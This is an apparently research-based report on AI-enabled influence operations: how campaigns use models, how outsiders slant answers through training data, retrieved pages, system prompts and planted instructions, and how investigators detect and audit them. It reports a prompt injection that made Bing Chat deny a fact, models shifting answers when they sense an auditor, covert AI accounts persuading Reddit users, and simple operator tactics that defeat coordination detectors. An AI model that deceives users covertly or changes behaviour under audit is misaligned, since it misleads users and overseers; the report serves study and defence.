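#### Stored requests

Investigators need stored requests to study past misuse. Microsoft keeps Azure OpenAI prompts and answers for up to 30 days and lets human reviewers see only flagged material. Approved customers with sensitive data can turn this storage off.

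A few customers limit data storage to avoid scrutiny. Anthropic found a research platform that served virologists in countries where Claude isn't available and used a zero data retention service to hide their requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. Still, a hospital or law firm may have excellent reasons to avoid storage, so Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its strongest models is easier to justify than keeping every request to every model.

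### Why open-weight models are harder to monitor

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the company that made the model receives no requests and has no account to ban. Running models privately has many legitimate uses. PayPal, for example, runs open-weight models inside its private network. If an inference provider hosts the model, that provider can monitor requests, but the model's maker usually can't.

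Criminals combine open-weight and commercial models. Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* reports that Xanthorox, which its sellers presented as a private AI for malware and phishing, actually ran on both commercial and open-source tools. Stricter monitoring by commercial providers may therefore push some misuse onto private machines. Investigators would then need other evidence, such as victims' network records, payments, or servers that attackers forget to secure.

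## How influence works when each person receives different text

A model can serve an influence campaign in two ways. An operator can use it to write many different messages, then publish them or send them to people directly. Alternatively, someone can slant the answers or writing suggestions that a widely used model gives people in private.

The operator of the chat service described earlier must reach the retired nurse and her neighbour, then keep them talking. An operator who wants to slant an assistant must first find a way to change its answers, but does not have to find an audience, because people already use the assistant. The nurse might ask it which hospital plan would shorten waiting times, with no reason to suspect that an outsider had influenced the answer.

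### Messages written for an audience

Many known influence campaigns still use models to produce published material that is the same for every reader. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes two of them. Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments, which appeared to attract little attention.

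Using AI doesn't necessarily make each propaganda article more persuasive. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, but readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

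Models also make it easy to vary the wording of messages. In *Social Media Influence Operations*, Meier (2023) predicted that fake accounts using models would copy and paste less and make fewer language errors, leaving investigators with fewer clues in the text. The operator needs no personal data for this, because a model usually words its answer differently each time. At the prices given earlier for OpenAI's small model Luna, a million messages of 200 tokens, each written from 500 tokens of instructions, would cost $340, though getting a million people to read them is much harder.

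### What the GoLaxy documents prove

The best-known evidence of a plan to influence people one by one comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to 399 pages of the company's internal documents in April 2025. An employee unhappy about pay and working conditions had apparently leaked them. The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, designed to follow political debate, pick out individuals and respond to them with suitable content.

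Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson described this kind of propaganda as already "operational" in an essay that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). They wrote that AI personas could hold what looked like a conversation with a user and adapt to that person's values and habits, but acknowledged that the documents contained no examples of such conversations. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), based on the same documents, reports that it is unclear whether GoLaxy ever used GoPro to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically.

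The documents' dates are another reason for doubt. Most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. According to the files, GoLaxy used fake profiles to counter opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law, after identifying thousands of people of interest among 180,000 Twitter accounts. That was about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the fake profiles probably couldn't have held the fluent, adaptive conversations that the essay describes. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, GoLaxy recommended messages and the use of bot networks, but that doesn't show anyone acted on the advice. The company also claimed to have profiles on 117 current and former members of the US Congress, but former American officials saw no evidence of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States.

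*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) places GoLaxy in a large Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion, mostly at home. Researchers who examined the fake accounts in the files found that they were at an early stage of development, and the fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. To look human, each persona posted from one device, with a stable network address and a fixed time zone. These precautions make coordination harder to detect, but they also make each additional persona more expensive, even when its text is cheap to produce.

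GoLaxy denies building a bot network or tools for psychological profiling, but it removed references to its national security work from its website after The New York Times contacted it, which makes the denial less convincing. The documents support the claim that GoLaxy gathered data for targeted persuasion, but they don't establish that it sent people individual messages written by AI.

### Where a slant can enter a model's answers

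An outsider who wants to slant a model's private answers has several possible points of entry, and the companies that build the model or the product have others.

| Point of entry | Who can use it | Whose answers may change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes enough text, including governments that control the press | Users of every product built on the model |
| Web sources that the model retrieves | Anyone whose pages the search finds | Users who ask about that subject in a product with web search |
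| System prompt | The application developer, or an insider | Users of that product |
| Planted instructions | Anyone who can place text where the model will read it | Users whose assistant reads that text |
| The provider's own choices | The model provider | Users of every product, if the choice affects the weights |

Planted instructions can change a model's answers as well as trigger actions. In tests by Greshake and colleagues, they led Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The other routes of influence don't require the model to follow an outsider's instructions.

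#### Training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies in *State media control influences large language models* to test whether government control of the press affects models. They found text coordinated by the Chinese state in open training datasets. When they trained an open-weight model further on such text, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China when asked in Chinese than in English.

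The training experiment matters because the difference between languages could have other causes, such as the views of people who write in Chinese online. The experiment doesn't show that the Chinese government set out to influence models. State media write for human readers, and model providers collect the text later.

The audits of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the team, has since given newer models half of a state-media phrase and checked whether they could complete it. They did so at substantially higher rates than the older models, which is evidence that they have memorised more of the material, though a model can complete a slogan without favouring the government behind it.

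#### Web sources and the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of more than 190 websites that publish pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a model for European languages, cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them, so some researchers think the network's main purpose is to get its stories into training data and chatbot searches, a tactic they call LLM (large language model) grooming. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

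Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this figure. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times in each of two countries, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. A Pravda site was cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of these used it to support disinformation.

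All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia, and none in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mainly unreliable ones. They present this as an alternative to grooming, but the two explanations overlap, because a propaganda network can deliberately publish the false stories that fill a void.

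Four larger or more recent audits make the picture clearer, though their headline numbers seem to conflict:

- InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on a study by Demos, a British think tank, of claims spread by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions.
- Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage.
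- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined answers about Latvia's parliamentary election in three languages.
- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, generated 6,000 questions from both Kremlin propaganda and news reports on Ukraine, and put them to five models.

| Audit | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 5% supported a false claim |
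| Demos, reported by InternetUA | 3,000 | About one in six supported or strengthened the outlet's claims; 52% refuted them |
| Global Disinformation Index | 256 on contested topics | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives, even for questions based on them |

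The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Let v be the share of people's questions that fall into a data void, a the rate of bad answers there, and b the rate elsewhere. The overall rate is then

v × a + (1 − v) × b

If a is 70%, b is 1% and v is 2%, the overall rate is about 2.4%. An audit of only void questions would report 70% for the same model. The values of v and b are invented, because outsiders don't know what people ask. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregate data on how people use chatbots, which would help outsiders learn this.

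The Latvian study is also evidence that data voids are only a partial explanation. Assistants cited hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of the hostile citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. Citations did not increase as the election approached, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants choose sources, not a coordinated attack. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified these sources as state-linked. A Russian-speaking voter in Riga may be influenced more by an ordinary search that favours Russian-language pages than by a secret network.

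#### The provider's choices

A provider can close some of these routes. The developers of TildeOpen removed the Pravda network and other EU-sanctioned sites from their training data. The Global Disinformation Index suggests a regularly updated list of sites for models to exclude. In Greene and Shapiro's tests, Google's Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Anthropic's Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. No model did best on all three measures, so each provider has room to improve.

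A provider that can exclude a propaganda site can also exclude a newspaper that criticises the provider. Users would have difficulty noticing, because the answer doesn't show which sources the provider left out. Publishing the list of excluded sources would let outsiders check at least this part of the system.

#### Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that Grok brought it up when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The modified prompt instructed the bot to give a particular response on a political topic.

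xAI acknowledged that someone had got around its usual review of prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company promised more checks on its employees. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, and that it published Grok's system prompts after the second one.

One edit to a prompt changed answers for a very large audience within hours, without any retraining. People noticed quickly because the answers were off topic and Grok posted them publicly on X. A slant that appeared only when someone asked about South Africa in a private chat would have been much harder to spot. The edit affected only one product, since another company using the same model through its API would have had its own system prompt.

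### Does such text change people's views?

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence that a writing assistant can shift opinions. In the experiment, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 set up to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good. Their answers to a later survey also moved towards the assistant's view.

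The effect on the posts is partly mechanical, since accepting a suggested sentence also puts its argument in the post. The survey result matters more because participants answered the survey without suggestions. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), a follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues with 2,582 participants, again found that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning participants about it didn't remove the effect.

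Conversation can also persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, then discussed it with a model that tried to persuade them. Conversations with GPT-4o changed views about 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

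### How much does personal information add?

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received personal details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. If the odds were even to begin with, that increase would raise the probability from 50% to 64.4%.

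That result is weaker evidence that personalisation works than people often assume. The margin of error was wide, from 26.0% to 160.7%. GPT-4 without personal details did not differ reliably from the human opponents, but this doesn't prove that the details made the difference. Showing that they did requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without them, and with 900 people spread over 12 conditions, each comparison has few participants.

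In a much larger study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added less than one point on average on the 100-point scale. Further training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and an operator can have a model do this without knowing anything about the reader.

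*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft by researchers at the University of Zurich, reports a field experiment with a similar result. AI accounts secretly joined a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. Personalised replies earned this mark 18% of the time and generic ones 17%. The researchers didn't formally publish the study after forum members objected that nobody had asked for their consent. People on that forum invite others to change their minds, so both rates would probably be lower elsewhere, but the comparison between them is still informative.

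Personal data therefore seem to add little persuasive power on average, but messages written without them are no easier to observe. An operator who stops using personal data may lose a point of persuasion, but the nurse and her neighbour will still receive different text because they ask different questions and the model varies its wording. Hackenburg and colleagues could analyse the conversations they studied because they ran the service and kept the transcripts. An outsider studying a similar service run by a campaign would neither run the service nor have its transcripts.

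AI influence can go unnoticed even when anyone can read the text. In the Reddit experiment, AI accounts posted for months, and the forum's moderators learned about them only when the researchers disclosed the experiment.

### From the laboratory to an election

Some of the change in opinion lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. This is a substantial share for a conversation of about ten minutes, but it was measured after a month without reminders and might differ after a month of advertising by both sides.

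The size of the effect also depends on how firmly people already hold their views. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before national elections in three countries. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were about 10 points. Changing a stated preference is also easier than changing a vote, since most people who move a few points will still prefer the same candidate.

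A larger problem is that researchers pay their participants to finish the conversation. Suppose a campaign contacts a million voters and 1% of them talk to its chatbot for ten minutes. If those 10,000 people move by 10 points and keep 40% of the change after a month, the average effect is then 4 points among them but only 0.04 points across the million. The laboratory figure therefore greatly overstates the whole campaign's effect, although the operator could still affect a very close contest, especially by finding the few undecided voters.

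A slanted assistant loses less of its audience because people have already chosen to use it, but they mostly ask about things unrelated to the slant, such as recipes or work emails. An operator who wants to stay hidden can slant answers only when the subject comes up naturally, and each of those answers may be a single paragraph rather than a ten-minute argument. The experiments on writing assistants are the closest evidence, but they measured attitudes soon after one writing task, so we can't infer from them how a slight bias would affect people over years of daily use, or whether people would eventually notice it.

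## How influence campaigns are detected when there is no shared text

Investigators have usually caught influence campaigns by finding repeated text. For an operator with fifty fake accounts, the quickest approach is to post the same thing from all of them. An operator who uses a model can generate different text for each account. If the operator also sends the messages privately, outsiders have no posts to compare.

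### How investigators find repetition

A single odd post is weak evidence of an influence campaign, so investigators compare accounts. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes software that links two accounts when they repost the same message, post identical or similar text, share the same web address or reply to the same post. These links are more informative when the accounts must act within a short time of each other to be linked. Thousands of unconnected people may share a news article in a week, but twenty accounts that keep sharing the same articles within a minute of each other are probably connected.

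Pacheco, Hui and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020). A program records traces of each account's behaviour, such as its images, the order of its hashtags and the times it posts. It then connects accounts whose traces are unusually similar and identifies groups of connected accounts. The team used the method to find coordinated Twitter accounts in five case studies, including ones on the Hong Kong protests and the Syrian civil war.

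Raw counts of matching posts can point to the wrong accounts, because busy news channels publish many similar posts about the same events. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, therefore take each channel's output into account. If two channels published n₁ and n₂ posts, and c pairs of those posts match, the strength of the link is

c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Two news channels with 900 posts each and 45 matching pairs score 45/900 = 0.05. Two campaign channels with 100 posts each and only 20 matching pairs score higher, at 20/100 = 0.2.

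A strong link between accounts still doesn't prove deception. Members of a trade union may post the same slogan on the same morning because they openly agreed to. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) warns that some coordinated patterns don't come from manipulation, so investigators also need evidence that the accounts are hiding who runs them.

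### A copied message and a reworded one

To compare wording, a program needs a number for how similar two messages are. A common choice is cosine similarity. If aᵢ is the number of times word i appears in the first message and bᵢ the number of times it appears in the second, the similarity is

Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 for messages with the same words in the same proportions and 0 for messages with no words in common. Here are three invented messages:

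- "The hospital will close its emergency ward in June"
- "The hospital will shut its emergency ward in June"
- "From June, patients lose urgent care at our hospital"

Each message has nine different words, so each square root is 3 and the bottom of the fraction is 9. The first two messages share eight words, which gives 8/9, or about 0.89. The first and third share only "June" and "hospital", which gives 2/9, or about 0.22.

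Antonakaki and Ioannidis treat posts as near-duplicates if their similarity score is at least 0.6. Their measure also compares pairs of neighbouring words and gives rare words more weight. On the simple measure, the copied pair scores well above 0.6 and the reworded pair well below it, even though all three messages make much the same claim.

A program can also compare the meanings of messages. A language model converts each message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. The program then applies the same formula to the two lists. With a model trained on several languages, this method can match an English post with its Russian translation. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set a stricter threshold of 0.85 for this method.

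### What rewording removes

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) expected, as Meier did, that models would make propaganda harder to find by varying its wording. They also foresaw one-to-one chatbots as a new tactic.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested the first prediction on 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram, most of which posted about the wars in Gaza and Iran. Researchers rarely know which real channels belong to a campaign, so the pair created their own campaigns and added them to a stored copy of the data. Each campaign had 5 to 20 fake channels, which published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and one or four posts that pushed an invented claim.

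The table gives each detector's score before and after the operator changes tactics. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector compares | Operator's change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Rewords each post | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Same link within an hour | Leaves out the link | 1.00 | About chance |
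| Posts in the same two-minute periods | Spreads posts over six hours | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words within six hours | Drops distinctive names from reworded posts | 0.86–0.93 | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | Drops distinctive names and posts the claim once a day instead of four times | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 |

It takes an operator almost no effort to make the changes that defeat the first three detectors. Comparing the meanings of posts works much better. It detected every campaign that posted its claim four times a day, including those with half their channels in Russian and half in English.

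The scores for quiet campaigns are high but of little practical use. A score of 0.94 means about 6% of ordinary channels outrank a typical campaign channel. With 195 ordinary channels, that is about 12, enough to fill a list of the ten most suspicious channels. An analyst who checked the list would find at most one campaign channel.

Lowering the threshold finds more of the campaign but also flags more innocent channels. At the threshold that caught 80% of the channels in the quietest campaign, the detector also flagged 16.6% of ordinary ones. These errors affected some political groups far more than others. The detector flagged 27% of channels sympathetic to Iran and its allies, 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies or state media naturally resemble one another, so the detector can flag them even when they aren't part of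 a campaign. The exact percentages are uncertain because some groups were small, but a platform that removed every flagged channel would silence some communities more than others.

In a further test, a model also wrote the posts of the ordinary channels. Comparing the meanings of posts was then barely better than guessing, because the simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as strongly as real ones did. Real channels may also become more alike as more people write with models, though probably not to the same degree, since every simulated channel used the same model. Some of the simulated ordinary channels also repeated the campaign's claims in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them as members of the campaign.

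Real operators could be harder to catch than those in the tests, because they can use older accounts and adapt when a platform removes some of them, or easier, because they can be careless. Antonakaki and Ioannidis didn't test the hardest case for any comparison of meaning, in which each person receives a different argument. The messages to the retired nurse and her neighbour might share only a candidate, as millions of sincere messages do.

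### What an operator's behaviour can reveal

Investigators can also look at how an account behaves over time. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, argues for this after testing four small models that run on ordinary computers. Each model played eight political characters, such as a sarcastic far-right one, in 180 discussions from Reddit. The models produced 11,520 replies and never refused, so safety training does little to stop an operator who uses such a model.

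The choice of character affected the replies much more than the choice of model did, so a detector that looks for a particular model's style would miss much of what shapes them. The characters also kept their political views and tone across very different subjects. Olejnik suggests treating this excessive consistency as a warning sign, whereas a real person might be sarcastic about taxes and gentle about a neighbour's illness. Investigators could also question a suspicious account, for example by putting the same argument to it in several ways or checking whether its answers match personal details it gave in an earlier conversation.

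The idea is promising, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would work. The replies were all machine-generated and scored by a model, so the experiment didn't measure how consistent real people are. A committed activist may also sound the same on every subject. An operator who knows about the test can tell the model to vary the mood of its replies.

An account's history is harder to fake than its posts, because a model can write a post in a second but can't backdate an account, although an operator can buy an old one. Outsiders can study account behaviour only while the platform gives them access to the data. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, studied Botometer, a free service that estimated how likely a Twitter account was to be automated. Members of the public made more than a million checks between 2020 and 2023. Checks then fell from about 520 a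 day to none within weeks, as Twitter restricted access to its data.

### Can software recognise AI-written text?

Another approach is to judge whether a machine wrote the text, regardless of any coordination. People do this about as well as chance. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites accuracy of 50% to 52%. Practice may not help much. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week contest in which 108 student teams built bots to sway a simulated election. The bots wrote about seven million posts, yet the students felt no more confident afterwards that they could spot a bot. The survey measured confidence, not skill, and only 83 students answered the second round.

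Many automatic detectors calculate how predictable each token is to a language model and average the results over the whole text, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable. An average over ten tokens varies much more than one over 200, so a short text gives weaker evidence of whether a machine wrote it.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured how text length affects three detectors. They set the threshold separately for each length so that the detectors would mistakenly flag about 5% of human texts. The best detector caught 59% of machine-written texts at 200 tokens but only 10.5% at ten tokens, roughly the length of the hospital messages above. Their formula implies that one of the weaker detectors would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%.

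Suppose a platform receives 100,000 ten-token posts, 1,000 of them machine-written. At those rates, the best detector would catch 105 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 4,950 human ones, so about 98% of its warnings would be false. With a threshold set for 200-token texts, the same detector flagged 29% of ten-token human texts, rather than 5%. The other two detectors wrongly flagged fewer human texts when the texts were short than when they were long, but missed more machine-written text as a result.

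Some detectors do very well on other material. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI-written texts, which included news articles, research abstracts and Reddit posts. However, 200 human texts are too few to rule out a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, a platform that checked a million human posts a day could wrongly flag up to 15,000 of them as AI-written.

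Detector accuracy also depends on the language of the text and the model that wrote it. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-generated. Dawkins (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated 505,159 social media posts with various models and found that detectors worked when researchers had access to the model that wrote the posts. They did far worse when the posts came from a private fine-tuned model, which a capable operator would probably use.

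Even a perfect AI-text detector would detect AI use, not deception. It would flag a shopkeeper who asks a model to tidy up a complaint about parking and miss a paid propagandist who types every word. Detector results are therefore more useful as one clue among several, for instance when a group of accounts that claim to be local pensioners all post machine-written text.

### Looking into private conversations

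All of these methods need text to examine, and nobody publishes a collection of everyone's conversations with AI models. Investigators have four partial substitutes.

| Method | Who can use it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | The provider and other companies that handle the requests; some outside researchers, by law | Privately run models; requests that nobody stored; slants the provider prefers not to look for |
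| Test accounts | Anyone the service accepts as a user | Services that choose whom to contact; groups that no test account represents |
| Donated conversations | Researchers who can recruit volunteers | People who don't volunteer; services that don't hand over users' data |
| Comparison across user profiles | Anyone with test accounts or donated conversations that include details about the user | A slant that is the same for everyone; profiles that nobody compares |

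#### Provider logs

Of these sources, only logs can cover nearly all of a service's users. A provider could search them for accounts that give a model similar political instructions, or check whether the model's answers on a subject changed overnight. The provider has less reason, though, to publish evidence that its own product is slanted.

European law may soon give outside researchers some access to ChatGPT data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. Schumacher (2026) reports in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that it is the first AI chatbot to fall under the act. From January 2027, approved researchers will be able to request data to study risks such as harm to elections. Other researchers will have a right only to publicly accessible data, which is of little use for studying private chats.

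It is unclear how much this will reveal. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, but many conversations involve no web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a related system that OpenAI must also assess for risks, but the question is unsettled. The rules also don't cover operators who run open-weight models on private servers.

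#### Test accounts

A researcher can open accounts, ask questions and save the answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) did this with three ChatGPT accounts. On two of them, ChatGPT had learned from earlier chats that the user held Republican or Democratic views. Three accounts can show that answers differ, but not how often. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a way to run many more accounts with AI agents, each playing a person with a given age, gender, race, education, American city and political type.

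Test accounts work best with a public assistant that anyone can use. They are much less useful against the service that talks to the nurse, because its operator chooses whom to contact. A researcher would need to get a test account onto the operator's list of voters, and the operator could drop any voter whose details didn't match public records.

Models also respond to signs that they are being audited. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on questions from American opinion surveys. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. Without any information about the user, their answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the most partisan questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, this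 fell to between 14% and 43%. An auditor who gave the models no information about the user would have missed this shift.

#### Comparison across user profiles

When there is no shared text to compare, auditors can pose as many different users and ask the same question. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used this method in 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. A scripted user revealed a randomly chosen political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT agreed with every kind of user, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any of them. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else.

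Different answers for different users don't prove that an outsider has interfered. Models learn in training to agree with users because people like agreement, and this tendency, called sycophancy, can produce the same pattern without any campaign. An auditor therefore needs a baseline, such as results from the same user profiles on the same product a month earlier. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped agreeing with liberal users on abortion but still agreed with conservatives. The average position had hardly moved, so a single bias score would have missed the change.

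Comparing products that share a model can also help locate the source of a slant. If only one product changes, its system prompt or web sources are the most likely cause. If all of them change on the same day, the auditor should suspect the model.

#### Donated conversations

Real users have histories that a test account can't easily imitate. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can give to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people this way. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which uses the same collection, the files include the user's messages, the answers, the time of each message and the model that wrote the answer. Researchers could use such records to look for a change in answers after a certain date, even if nobody suspected anything at the time.

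The 300 donors came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and had to agree to share their conversations. People with the most private conversations are probably the least likely to volunteer. Larger public collections have a similar problem. WildChat covers more than 2.6 million users, but they came to a free public service and consented to the possible release of their chats. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses WildChat and two other collections, and declines to estimate from them how often AI users in general discuss politics. Researchers can thus use donations to prove that a certain kind of answer occurred, but not to estimate reliably how many people received it.

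### How many conversations an audit needs

Suppose 0.1% of an assistant's answers are manipulated in a way that a checker would recognise, such as a false claim about a candidate. The formula given earlier for repeated attacks gives an auditor who checks 1,000 random answers a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 63%, of finding at least one manipulated answer. To reach 95%, the auditor needs about 2,995 checks. The answers must be a random sample of those that real users receive, which only someone with access to the logs can draw.

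A subtle slant is harder to find because no single answer need look wrong. An assistant might simply describe one hospital plan a little more warmly than another. The auditor then has to compare two groups of conversations, for instance from before and after a suspected change, and count the favourable answers in each. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of favourable answers, the number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

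(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so the audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the audit will detect a real shift of the chosen size four times out of five. For a shift from 50% to 52%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or roughly 9,800 conversations per group. A shift twice as large, from 50% to 54%, requires about a quarter as many.

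Even a large audit can be too small to detect a slight slant. Timoneda's 7,500 conversations average 250 for each system and topic. Comparing two groups of 125 would reliably reveal a shift from 50% to about 67%, but not a shift of two percentage points. The slant may also not last long enough to be measured. The edit to Grok's system prompt changed Grok's answers within hours, and an auditor who took a week to collect 9,800 conversations would have mixed slanted answers with normal ones.

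### When the audit leaves out the people who were targeted

Both calculations assume that the sample includes the people who receive the slanted answers. Suppose an operator slants answers about hospitals only for users who mention that they are nurses, and no test account does so. The auditor will see no manipulated answers, whether they run 1,000 checks or a million. Comparing two groups also fails, because half the answers are favourable in both.

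A random sample of all users would include too few nurses to reveal the slant. If nurses make up 1% of users and the slant moves the answers they receive from 50% to 70% favourable, the overall share rises by only 0.2 points, to 50.2%. Detecting that takes about 980,000 conversations per group. An auditor who tested nurses separately would need only 91 per group.

It is difficult to know whom to test. The AI agents described earlier can play people of three gender categories, four age brackets and nine political types, which makes 108 combinations even without race, education and city. Testing each with two groups of 91 would take 19,656 conversations, about as many as the single test for a two-point shift needs. At a 5% significance level, about five of the 108 tests would raise false alarms, so the auditor would have to repeat those with new conversations. None of the 108 profiles includes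 an occupation, so the audit would still miss the nurses.

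## How a campaign is traced to its operator

An investigator who has found a network of fake accounts, or an auditor who has found slanted answers, still doesn't know who is responsible. They usually trace the operator in steps, from a text to the model that generated it and eventually to whoever paid for the work. Each step needs different evidence, and no single company has all of it.

### From a text to a sponsor

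Suppose the retired nurse gives an investigator a message from the chat service that discussed hospital closures with her. The investigator would have to make five links.

| Link | Useful evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text to model | A watermark; the same text in a log | Model provider or inference provider |
| Model to account | A log entry with a time and an account number | The company that answered the request |
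| Account to application | API key, system prompt, user codes | Inference provider, router, application developer |
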